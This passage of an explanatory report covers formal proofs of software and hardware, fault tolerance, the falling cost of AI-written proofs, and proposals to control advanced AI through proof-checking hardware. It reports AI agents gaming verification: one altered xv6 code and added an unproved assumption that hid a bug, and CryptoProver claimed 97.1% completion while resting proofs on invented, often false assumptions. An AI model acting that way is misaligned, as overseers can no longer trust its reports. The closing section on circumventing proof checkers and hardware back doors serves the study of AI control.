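The new checkers soon had an important test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof, which he found with Claude's help, was about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that no human could read it all. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, said they had full confidence in the proof.

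Confidence in the proof came from several kinds of redundancy. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, dozens of people compiled the proof and obtained the same file. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the official checker, con-leche, its translation and several third-party checkers all accepted it. The checkers worked on a plain data file, so hidden instructions in the original code could not interfere. The checkers by other developers were particularly useful because Claude had helped write both the proof and con-leche.

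The checkers also run on hardware that can fail. At the flight computer's rate of 1,000 FIT, the chance of an undetected random fault during Nanoda's 28-minute run is about one in two million, and most such faults would make the checker crash or reject a valid step. Permanently defective processors are a more realistic concern, since roughly one in a thousand in large data centres sometimes miscalculates. But for a bad proof to keep passing, many unrelated machines would have to produce the same wrong result. Hardware faults therefore matter far less for checking a proof, which is done once and which anyone can repeat, than for a proved program that has to work for thousands of hours in a car.

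Mathematicians have not finished reviewing the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

According to Lean's manual, the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. The risk of proving the wrong statement was small for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement fits on one line and experts had examined it in Mathlib before Alpöge used it. The specification of an operating-system kernel has to describe the effect of every request a program can make, so it has many more places for a mistake. Nobody can write down a full statement of what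 a pedestrian detector should do. Proofs about such networks cover narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image don't alter the answer, and a network can have that property and still miss the same pedestrian every time.

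## Proofs that cover the hardware or its faults

seL4's proof assumes that the kernel's boot code, its assembly code and the hardware are correct. Researchers have tried to reduce such assumptions in two ways. Some extend the proof downwards, so that it rests on a description of the processor or even of its circuits. Others accept that hardware fails and include the failures in the machine model.

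### Proved stacks from 1989 to 2019

Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI), a small company in Texas, published the first proved "stack" in 1989. It consisted of a processor described down to its logic gates, an assembler, a compiler for a simple language and a few small programs, each with its own proof. In a stack, one layer's proof establishes what the next layer's proof assumes. For example, if the compiler's proof assumes that the "add" instruction adds, and the processor's proof shows that the circuits do add, the combined theorem holds without that assumption.

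CakeML, a compiler with a correctness proof, extended this approach to a realistic programming language. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw et al., 2019) connected it to Silver, a small processor with its own proof. The theorem describes what the processor reads and writes while it runs a compiled program. Silver ran on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, so the FPGA maker's software still had to be trusted. The program ran almost directly on the processor, one task at a time, without an operating system.

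### The xv6 theorem

A driving computer needs an operating system that runs many tasks on several cores. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified one such system, xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. AI agents wrote the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines including generated files, and the proof checker Rocq accepted it.

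The theorem concerns what appears on the console. If someone types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages, such as one reporting that the program could not start because memory ran out. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and restarts. If someone saves a word to a file and the power then goes off and on again, a command that displays the file must print that word. If a user replaces the command program itself with nonsense, the theorem no longer restricts the output, but it still guarantees that the kernel's own data stay consistent.

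The proof applies to the exact bytes of the finished kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The compiler had replaced a division by 360 in the source code with a shift and a multiplication by a 19-digit constant, which gives the right answer only for multiples of 360. The proof therefore had to show that the kernel uses this step only on multiples of 360.

RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, publishes an official model of how a core carries out each instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of memory, devices and power to it. One important part is the page table, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical addresses and so determines which memory the program can reach.

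| Part of the machine | What can happen in the model |
|---|---|
| Page tables | A core can read or mark an entry while another core is changing it |
| Interrupts | One can arrive before any instruction, and the interrupted task may continue on another core |
| Cores | Eight run at once, and their individual reads and writes can interleave in any order |
| Disk | It reads and writes memory directly and can complete requests in any order |
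| Power | It can fail at any step, even within an instruction, which erases the memory but not the disk |

There are too many possible orders of events to check one by one, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which code may change a memory location only if its part of the proof "owns" that location. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. xv6 prevents this with a lock that only one core can hold at a time. In the proof, taking the lock transfers ownership of the counter to that core, and releasing it gives ownership back. The proof can then treat the addition as if the core were running alone, and a general theorem guarantees that the separate parts of the proof combine to cover every possible order of events.

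Cores also delay their writes, so one core may read a value that another has already replaced. The model keeps a list of all writes and records how much of the list each core must have seen. Special instructions advance a core's position in the list, and the proof shows that xv6 uses them wherever reading an old value could do harm.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem restricts what the kernel can output but doesn't guarantee any output, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. A braking system would need a further proof that each response arrives in time. The theorem also does not rule out one program reading another's secrets. RISC-V allows chips to reorder memory accesses in ways the model does not, so the theorem does not cover chips that use those extra reorderings.

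The definitions behind the console theorem take up 4,627 lines, not counting the official processor model, and people still have to check them. At one point the agents had proved that files survive a crash, but the theorem was useless because in their version the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

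### Bugs in the kernel and in the model

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. At least two of the kernel bugs came from a mismatch between the software and the hardware. After xv6 loaded a new program, a core could still execute old instructions from its instruction cache. xv6 also relied on the processor to mark page-table entries as used, but the RISC-V specification requires the kernel to switch this feature on. Developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer and starts with the feature on.

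The official RISC-V model also had a bug. When a core marked a page-table entry as used, it wrote the entry back without checking that the entry was still valid. If another core had just deleted the entry, this write restored it, so a program could regain access to memory that the kernel had taken away. The model's developers confirmed the bug. When the agents later moved the whole proof to Lean, they also found a bug in the tool that translates the model for Lean.

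Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the mistake in the model because it permitted something harmful, which prevented them from completing the proof. The opposite mistake, leaving out something that real chips do, is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier and nobody notices.

### Testing the model against real machines

Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked for such omissions by writing 77 short test programs and running them on QEMU, a commercial RISC-V board, and a simulation of a third design, CVA6. Each test left its results in a page of memory. They had to prove that the model could produce every page they observed.

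The tests revealed 35 discrepancies, some of which were serious. The disk model completed requests in the order they arrived, but QEMU's disk sometimes reordered them, so part of the proof had to change too. The first memory model did not allow for delayed writes, which occurred when QEMU ran on an ordinary PC. The board kept executing old instructions after a program had changed them, and the instruction cache model now allows this. At least two discrepancies remain. The official model describes a particular design for the cache of recent address translations, but QEMU behaves differently. The model also gives access to only the first core's timer and interrupt registers, so it cannot reproduce what the board did when the tests ran on its other cores.

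The 77 tests found 35 discrepancies, which suggests that even careful people make many mistakes when they describe hardware, so there may well be more. The evidence is also better for QEMU than for any chip, because the board and CVA6 don't have the disk that xv6 uses, and the board lacks some of the processor features xv6 needs. Still, xv6's proof covers the boot code, assembly code and address translation, all of which seL4's developers have to assume are correct in their own system. The xv6 proof still assumes that its written model of the hardware is accurate, but anyone can test that model.

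### A stack that ends in a chip design

The xv6 proof assumes that a core follows the RISC-V model but does not show that any circuit does. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) also covers hardware. Hickey directed a group of AI agents that built a compiler, a small program for running several tasks, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor.

Lean checks the proofs about the software in this stack and about some of the circuits. A program then writes those circuits out in Verilog, a hardware description language. An automatic tool checks the steps from the Verilog to the finished network of logic gates by searching for any case in which two versions of a circuit would behave differently. If it finds none, the versions are equivalent. Hickey could not use Lean for these steps because no public tool could translate arbitrary Verilog into Lean.

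Proofs cover only part of the chip. In the design Hickey submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit between clock cycles, came from sources that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the circuits containing the other 614 directly in Verilog. For those, an equivalence check can show that the gates match the Verilog, but not that the Verilog is correct. Hickey later submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops but does not say what share of those came from checked sources. The chip does not physically exist yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

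### Why every proof stops at the transistor

A proof about a circuit treats each logic gate as a rule. An inverter, for example, outputs 1 when its input is 0. In a real chip, the inverter is a pair of transistors whose output voltage takes time to rise. Heat, wear or a dip in the supply voltage can delay that rise past the end of the clock cycle.

A researcher could prove the rule from equations for the current through a transistor. That proof would assume that the equations describe the particular transistor, which only measurement can support, so Fetzer's objection applies to the equations too. Hickey's method accepts the objection by allowing a theorem to rest on openly stated assumptions from other disciplines, and his example is semiconductor physics.

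Even a perfect proof down to the gates would not cover particle strikes. The xv6 model includes power failures but not bit flips. Adding bit flips to the model without changing the system would make the theorem false, because one flip in a page table could give a program access to the kernel's memory. A theorem that allows for faults therefore needs a system that handles them.

### Theorems that allow one fault

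Perry, Mackey and colleagues (2007) designed such a system in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language*. Their theorem has roughly this form:

If at most one fault occurs while the program runs, the machine either produces the same output as it would without the fault or reports an error before it produces any wrong output.

A fault here changes the value in one register, a small store inside the processor, to any other value. Suppose a program has to send a brake pressure of 50. It calculates the pressure twice, once in registers that Perry and colleagues label green and once in registers they label blue. A green instruction places the value and its destination in a queue. A blue instruction then supplies its own copies of both, and the hardware writes the value to memory only if the two pairs match. If a particle has changed the green 50 to 114, the machine reports an error.

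An optimising compiler could easily undo this protection. Because it removes repeated calculations, it might calculate the pressure once and copy it into both registers. A fault before the copying would then corrupt both values, and they would still match. The language therefore gives every value a colour, and a type checker rejects any program that mixes the two calculations. The checker examines the compiled instructions, so engineers do not have to trust the compiler. Perry and colleagues proved the theorem once, for every program that passes the check. In their measurements, the protected programs took 34% longer to run.

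The theorem compares a faulty run with a fault-free one, so it cannot show that 50 was the right pressure. That requires an ordinary correctness proof. With both proofs, engineers know that the program either meets its specification or reports an error, provided that no second fault occurs and error-correcting codes protect the memory. They also need a processor with the special green and blue instructions, which commodity chips do not have.

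### Theorems about probabilities

The programming language Rely (2013) replaces the limit of one fault with a probability for each operation. It is meant to let programs such as video encoders run on more economical hardware that is sometimes wrong. *Programming Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin and Misailovic, 2020) explains that the programmer states the minimum probability that a result is correct, and an automatic analysis checks whether the program meets this requirement on a given machine.

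Suppose a car's program contains two lines:

gap = obstacle − car

brake = (gap < limit)

The first line reads two numbers and subtracts one from the other. The second reads two numbers and compares them. That makes six operations. If each is correct with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷, and everything else is reliable, the decision is correct with probability of at least

(1 − 10⁻⁷)⁶ ≈ 0.9999994.

The program therefore meets a requirement of 0.999999. The true probability is probably higher, because a slightly wrong gap usually leads to the same decision, but Rely counts only runs without a fault. This keeps the analysis simple, because it does not have to model how a fault changes a number.

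Carbin and Misailovic work through a larger example, in which a video encoder searches 20 blocks of an image for the one most similar to a given block. Each comparison takes 2,564 unreliable operations, about ten for each of the block's 256 pixels. The result is correct with probability at least (1 − 10⁻⁷)⁵¹²⁸⁰, or 0.994885, which meets the programmer's requirement of 0.99. Errors can build up with each pass through a loop, so the analysis needs a limit on the number of passes for loops like this one.

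A low probability of error per run can still mean a high error rate per hour. If the braking program runs 30 times a second, it makes 108,000 decisions an hour, and the guarantee allows about 0.065 wrong ones an hour, or 65 million FIT. The fault probability of 10⁻⁷ represents hardware designed to be less reliable in order to save energy, and a normal processor is far more reliable. Guaranteeing 10 FIT for the same program would require each operation to fail no more than about once in 65 trillion times.

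Rely also assumes that some parts of the machine never fail, including the circuits that fetch instructions and control their order. This is a strong assumption for an AI accelerator, because faults in a GPU's control circuits did some of the most extensive damage in Tung and colleagues' simulation. Rely further assumes that no fault lasts beyond one operation, which excludes permanently defective chips. For a neural network, "correct" would mean only that the answer is the same as it would be on perfect hardware.

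### Redundant copies of seL4

In *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores*, Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone (2019) ran two or three complete copies of a system on different cores of ordinary processors and compared what the copies did. Each copy included the seL4 kernel, the drivers and the applications.

The difficulty is keeping healthy copies identical. If a timer interrupt reaches one copy just before it reads a counter and another just after, their results may differ without any fault. The looser of the two designs synchronizes the copies at events such as requests to the kernel. The tighter design delivers interrupts at exactly the same point in each copy, so it works with more kinds of application but needs more coordination. Keeping the copies synchronized adds little time to programs that mostly calculate and more to those that constantly use the kernel or devices.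 In either design, each extra copy occupies a core and its own share of the memory.

Comparing the copies can detect faults almost everywhere except in the connections to devices that the system has only one of. If a camera's interface corrupts an image before the system copies it, every copy works with the same wrong image. Shen and colleagues tested their design by injecting faults but did not prove a theorem about it. The design reduces the danger from random faults but adds code to the kernel to synchronize the copies, and seL4's existing proofs do not cover that code.

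### Measuring what remains

When a theorem proves that a system tolerates one fault, engineers need to know how often two faults occur together rather than how often one occurs. Suppose a brake controller has 1,000 FIT of register faults and starts afresh every hundredth of a second. If faults are independent, two strike in the same cycle at a rate of about 10⁻⁹ FIT, a billionth of the usual aviation target of 1 FIT. But if one fault in a hundred damages both copies of a value, faults that the theorem does not cover occur at a rate of 10 FIT.

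Engineers can measure that share by exposing chips to a particle beam, which produces faults quickly. To support a rate of 1 FIT, they have to show that no more than one fault in a thousand affects both copies. Observing 3,000 faults, none of which affects both copies, would be enough for 95% confidence. That experiment is practical, whereas testing the whole system to the same standard would take 3 billion hours.

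The result would apply only to the kind of fault tested in the experiment. A beam imitates the effects of cosmic rays, but not a manufacturing defect in a multiplier. If the green and blue calculations both use the defective multiplier, they can produce the same wrong brake pressure. Running the copies on separate cores, as Shen and colleagues do, would usually expose such a defect.

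## What verified software and fault-tolerant hardware cost

The cost of a correctness proof is mostly labour, which a developer pays for once however many computers run the program, while fault-tolerant hardware adds to the price of every computer. For decades the labour was so expensive that few developers considered a proof, but in 2026 AI systems began to do most of the work.

### Proofs written by hand

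*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original proof of seL4 at about 20 person-years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* mistakenly reports that the proof took twenty years. A person-year is one person's work for a year, so a team can finish 20 of them in much less time. Klein and colleagues attributed about nine of the person-years to tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 to proving the kernel itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years.

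Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and that the proof and its supporting material come to about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C.

If a person-year costs $200,000, the seL4 proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C. Klein and colleagues compared their costs with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for software certified to a high security grade, and the seL4 project has elsewhere used a figure of about $1,000. By either figure, the proof was cheaper than conventional high assurance. But this is weak evidence, because the two rules of thumb differ tenfold and the comparison comes from seL4's own developers.

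Changing the program also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities, updating the proof took around another person-year, according to Donaldson. He quotes DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who predicted this problem in a 1979 critique. They thought a determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that would never change, but real programs have to change. Large programs are harder still to verify. An analysis of the seL4 proofs and other large developments suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so doubling the statement makes the proof about four times as long.

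CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, was a smaller project. Donaldson counts 42,000 lines, with about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 to define the languages it translates between, and 32,000 for the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about three person-years, while Tom's Hardware reports six years. The estimates may be for different versions, because CompCert kept growing after its first release.

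### Proofs written by AI agents

Donaldson spent twelve years on formal methods before moving to random testing, because proofs did not scale to large programs. He now thinks they might scale, and dates the change to the AI models of late 2025. Because a proof checker verifies every step, a developer doesn't have to read an AI-written proof or trust the system that wrote it.

xv6, the teaching kernel from MIT, is close to seL4 in size and allows a direct comparison. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days to verify its 6,657 lines, including the time to build their framework. The proof has 1.6 million lines, of which tools generated about 330,000 and AI agents wrote the rest. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, such as an instruction to finish the proof of a particular function. The true number is higher, because about 9% of the session records are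 missing.

The project cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rent for several large virtual machines. This leaves out the largest cost, the labour of two people over 102 days. They worked less than one person-year in total, which would cost under $200,000 at the rate used for seL4. seL4 needed about twenty times as much labour.

Updating the proof also became much easier. The xv6 proof describes the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small change to the source can move addresses throughout the program and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the source 26 times, and the median proof update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours. Most of these repairs were mechanical, so they are not comparable to re-proving seL4 after adding a major feature. Moving to a corrected version of the official processor model took 10.9 hours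 because the proofs about page tables also had to change.

Companies have used the same approach on widely used software. Microsoft is gradually rewriting SymCrypt, the Windows cryptographic library, in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. Some of the verified code was already in use, and some was experimental.

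Early in the project, one component of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people took a few days to review the result. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain because their tools and the AI models changed so much during the project. The verified Rust code was generally faster than the C code it replaces.

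*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. Their system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a library used by the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in AI model costs. Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the same library, at a labour cost of about $250,000 at the rate used above.

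The two efforts started from different points. CryptoProver received statements of what each public function must do, along with a library of definitions and mathematical facts, and then worked out the intermediate statements and the proofs. The system blocked access to the earlier proof, but parts of it may still have been in the model's training data. CryptoProver also verified chacha20, an encryption library that had no earlier proof.

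The $3,000 for xv6 reflects flat subscription fees, whereas the CryptoProver project paid for each use of the model, at an average of $41 an hour. At that rate, the 2,153 hours that agents worked on xv6 would have cost about $88,000. With the researchers' time, the total would be at most about $43 per line of code, roughly a tenth of the figure for seL4. This estimate is rough because agents on the two projects may have used the model at different rates.

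In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the code that encrypts Signal's messages. Its AlphaProof Code system worked on the compiled program for Arm processors, so the proof does not depend on the compiler. Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine instructions. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The researchers also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

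Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google refused to say what the verification cost. The researchers acknowledged that they had a head start, because Signal's developers had already verified smaller parts of the code. One of the researchers, Swarat Chaudhuri, said the method is still a long way from working for all the world's software.

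Hickey had the smallest budget. He worked evenings and weekends for five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions, and directed the agents that built his compiler, multitasking program and partly verified chip design. He notes that he is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others would get the same result.

### How far to trust the new prices

All of these figures come from the people who did the work, most of whom are experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified file systems for years before they began on xv6, which Kaashoek helped to write. Google sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in good results. No independent team has repeated any of the projects and published its own figures. The proofs are easier to trust than the figures, because anyone with the files can run the proof checker.

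The programs differ too. A cryptographic function does a fixed calculation on a limited amount of data, and a published standard defines the right answer. A kernel must handle interrupts, devices and several cores at once. Lines of proof are a poor way to compare such projects. CompCert has about five lines of proof for each line of the compiler, SymCrypt has 14, and xv6 has 240. The xv6 ratio is high partly because the proof deals with individual machine instructions and partly because no person had to write it out. When agents later translated the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, it shrank by about half.

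The success of cheap models also depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. An earlier attempt with GPT-4 proved 27% of a different selection. In both cases people had already stated the theorems. Zhang's model also received the relevant definitions and earlier results, and finding those intermediate results is a large part of the work in a new proof.

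Even with these reservations, the cost has clearly fallen. The xv6 and seL4 projects both built a framework and verified a small kernel, and the xv6 proof covers more of the machine. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of three, the newer xv6 proof would still have cost much less.

### What has not become cheap

A proof checker cannot confirm that a theorem states what people meant to prove. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a cryptography company used AI to check 30 pages of mathematics. The main bottleneck was writing the definitions and statements that people had to trust, which was harder than writing the proofs. The AI's definitions worked but were hard to read, which is a serious problem because the definitions and statements are the only part people must read.

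Computer scientists have long disagreed about how hard it is to write specifications. Donaldson cites Anthony Hall, who argued that any practising engineer can learn the mathematics needed. Donaldson has found writing specifications harder than Hall suggests. Both can be right, because the notation may be simple even when it is hard to decide what a system should do in every situation.

Ho and colleagues had the advantage of official standards, which they copied into Lean almost line by line so that reviewers could compare the two. They ran the Lean version on the official test examples and proved properties it should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Their proof still relies on the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and descriptions of special processor instructions, which people transcribed from manufacturers' manuals. It does not cover secrets that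 leak through timing.

The Signal proof has a longer list of things to trust. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, it depends on about 26,000 lines that specify the protocol and describe the machine, and it assumes that the basic cryptographic functions are correct. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them, which is longer than the whole project took. At the same rate, the 4,627 lines of definitions behind the xv6 theorem would take a little over a week.

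To make specifications easier to read, Hickey has his agents restate each one in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the simpler version. A reader who checks only the simpler version may miss part of what the agents proved, but cannot conclude that they proved more than they did. The method doesn't help if the person who commissioned the program forgot a requirement, so Hickey has agents question him about his aims before work begins.

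Agents also need people to choose the structure of a large proof. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich began on the file system, the agents described every operation in terms of individual bytes on the disk, which made the statements too long for the agents to finish the proofs. The proofs succeeded after the researchers had the agents define files and directories first. On several other tasks, the agents kept adding cases for days without making progress. The researchers discarded that work and started again with a more precise goal, and three of these tasks needed three attempts.

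Agents sometimes avoid the problem instead of solving it. While trying to prove one function of xv6, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a real bug. Sun and colleagues found the same behaviour on a larger scale. An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had completed 97.1% of the checks for curve25519-dalek. A manual audit showed that 11 of its proofs rested on assumptions the agent had invented, ten of which were false for some inputs. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

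That version had instructions not to invent assumptions, but nothing enforced them. The only rule enforced by a program, a ban on changing the specification, was never broken. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for the other rules. Fixing the 11 bad proofs then cost only $45, because the model could produce correct versions once it started afresh. Such checks are cheap to run, but discovering what they should look for took 52 hours of failed runs and a manual audit.

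### The price of fault tolerance

ECC in server memory has among the lowest overheads of any protection against random faults. It requires 12.5% more memory bits, or 25% for a DDR5 code that survives the loss of a chip. Gao and colleagues' checksums make each matrix multiplication take about 12% longer.

Protecting everything a processor does costs much more. Two processors that check each other need about twice the hardware and power of one, and three that vote need about three times as much. The cost of the whole computer rises by less, because the processors can often share sensors, casing and memory, but a fault in a shared part then affects all of them.

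Spare parts are a less expensive way to keep a large cluster running. Meta keeps eight of every 72 accelerators in its Prometheus cluster idle as spares, so it buys 12.5% more than it uses. At that rate, a cluster of a million accelerators would have about 111,000 spares. Spares only help once somebody notices a failure, so an accelerator that silently miscalculates stays in service.

Radiation-hardened chips are the most expensive option per unit of computing. Manufacturers change the circuits or the production process so that radiation causes fewer errors and less lasting damage. They sell these chips in small numbers, mainly for spacecraft, and testing takes years. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses a RAD750, a hardened version of a desktop processor from 1997. The RAD750 runs at up to 200 MHz, and press reports have put its price at $200,000 or more.

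The rover carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, whose main processor was a commodity smartphone chip. Its four cores run at more than 2 GHz, for a total of over 40 times as many clock cycles per second as the rover's processor, and such chips cost tens of dollars. Ingenuity's designers accepted a higher risk of errors and added some redundancy. Two processors made for cars handled the flight controls, and another chip could switch between them.

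NASA planned five flights for Ingenuity, and it made 72 in nearly three years. It crashed on its last flight, in January 2024. NASA's investigators concluded that the likely cause was smooth sand, which had too few features for the camera-based navigation system to track. A radiation-hardened processor would have had the same problem. Still, one helicopter does not show that commodity chips are safe in space, and losing an experimental aircraft mattered far less to NASA than losing the rover would have.

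In the table, the hardware figures are for one computer or cluster, and the proof figures are for one program.

| Measure | Faults it addresses | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by hand (seL4) | Design faults in the program | About 20 person-years | Mistakes in the specification or machine model; all hardware faults |
| Proof by AI agents (xv6) | Design faults in the program | Under one person-year, under $3,000 in subscriptions, and rented machines | The same, plus the risk that nobody reads the specification closely |
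| ECC in server memory | Single bit flips in stored data | 12.5% more memory bits | Some errors of several bits; wrong calculations |
| Checksums | Errors in matrix multiplication | About 12% more time | Small errors; faults in other circuits |
| Two processors that compare results | Random faults in one processor, which the computer detects but cannot correct | About twice the processing hardware | Shared faults; design faults |
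| Three processors that vote | Random faults in one processor, which the others outvote | About three times the processing hardware | Shared faults; design faults |
| Spare accelerators | Failures that somebody has detected | 8 of every 72 accelerators idle | Silent data corruption |
| Radiation-hardened chips | Particle strikes and radiation damage | Thousands of times the price, for a much slower chip | Design faults; most other causes of wear |

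### Spending a fixed budget

The bound on the chance of failure adds up the chances from separate causes, and a designer can use it to decide what to buy. The total can never be lower than its largest term, so it makes sense to reduce that term first.

Suppose a company is building braking computers for 200,000 cars and has $20 million to spend on reliability. Its engineers estimate 2,400 dangerous failures per billion hours (2,400 FIT): 2,000 from bit flips in memory, 300 from design faults in the program, and 100 from wrong calculations in the processor. These figures, and the prices and effects below, are invented.

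| Step | Cost | Memory | Program | Processor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2,000 | 300 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Add ECC, at $5 a car | $1 million | 20 | 300 | 100 | 420 |
| Prove the program correct | $4 million | 20 | 30 | 100 | 150 |
| Add a second processor core, at $20 a car | $4 million | 20 | 30 | 5 | 55 |

If the company had started with the second core, it would have spent $4 million to reduce the total by only 4%. After the three steps, it has $11 million left. A third core would let a car keep driving after one core fails, but it would not remove the remaining 5 FIT, which come from faults that the cores share. The largest part of the total is now the 30 FIT from mistakes in the specification and the machine model, so the company should spend next on reviewing the requirements and testing the model against the real chip.

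The largest term may be so expensive to reduce that the money is better spent on another. The company can compare options by dividing each one's reduction in FIT by its price. ECC removes 1,980 FIT per million dollars, the proof removes 68 and the second core removes 24. If the proof cost $40 million, it would remove only 7 FIT per million dollars, and the second core would be the better choice of the two. If AI agents reduced the proof's price to $300,000, it would remove 900 FIT per million dollars.

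The number of cars also matters. A company that makes only 500 vehicles would pay $10,000 in total for the second cores but still $4 million, or $8,000 a vehicle, for a proof by hand. A $300,000 proof would cost $600 a vehicle, which is expensive but no longer unreasonable. Cheaper proofs therefore help most with products sold in small numbers, such as medical devices and industrial controllers.

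The program's 300 FIT is the least certain number in the calculation, because testing before release cannot confirm such a low rate. If the true rate is 3,000 FIT and the proof still removes nine-tenths of it, the proof removes 675 FIT per million dollars. ECC is still the better first purchase, but the three steps leave 325 FIT instead of 55. If the true rate is 30 FIT, the second core should come before the proof. Repeating the calculation with both values before spending anything will show whether the order changes, and if it does, better evidence is worth paying for.

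A neural network can add more dangerous failures than these three measures remove. If missed obstacles add 5,000 FIT, the total starts at 7,400 FIT, and the three measures together reduce it only to 5,055. The company would then do better to spend most of its money on a second kind of sensor or on more training data for the situations in which the network fails.

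## Whether guarantees for advanced AI can rest on proofs and trusted hardware

Engineers normally use correctness proofs to protect people from programmers' mistakes. Some researchers want to use proofs for the harder task of controlling AI systems that may become more capable than people and may try to get around any restriction. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out such a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

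### The proposal

An AI's calculations can harm people only through actions in the world, which need hardware such as a drone, a DNA synthesiser or the GPUs that run the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want this hardware to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys stated rules. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s for modest purposes, such as showing that a program handles each kind of data correctly.

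Some of the rules could be simple. A chip might run a program only in a certain place, only until an expiry date, or only while a regulator keeps sending it digital tokens. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to make a virus. The design software, the GPUs, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all of them.

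Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a large neural network would discover a method and an AI would rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof, since they don't expect anyone to prove much about the network's weights. They call this part of the plan controversial. A network that nobody understands could still recommend actions, as long as it supplied a proof of safety for each one.

### Where the argument depends on hardware

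| Step in the argument | What the hardware has to do |
|---|---|
| People specify what a machine may do | Nothing yet |
| An AI writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification | Nothing, because the checker will reject a bad proof |
| A small checker examines every step of the proof | Calculate correctly |
| The machine runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof | Prevent anyone from bypassing the checker or swapping the program afterwards |
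| The program behaves as the proof predicts | Match the machine model |
| No AI can prove a false theorem, so even a hostile AI has to obey the specification | All of the above, even under attack |

The plan's main attraction is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker for the Metamath proof system has only about 300 lines of code. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof or the AI that wrote it.

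Tegmark and Omohundro describe the hardware needed for checking as cheap and extremely reliable, but they acknowledge that the security of the whole system depends on it and list tamper detection among the unsolved problems. A device might erase its cryptographic keys if its temperature, radiation and movement sensors detect an attack, but an attacker could then disable it by setting off the sensors. Someone could also add a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door, and a proof about the original design would not reveal it.

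To save time, the operating system would keep a record of which programs had passed the check. That record would need as much protection as the checker, because altering it could let an unproved program run.

### Whether every safe program has a proof

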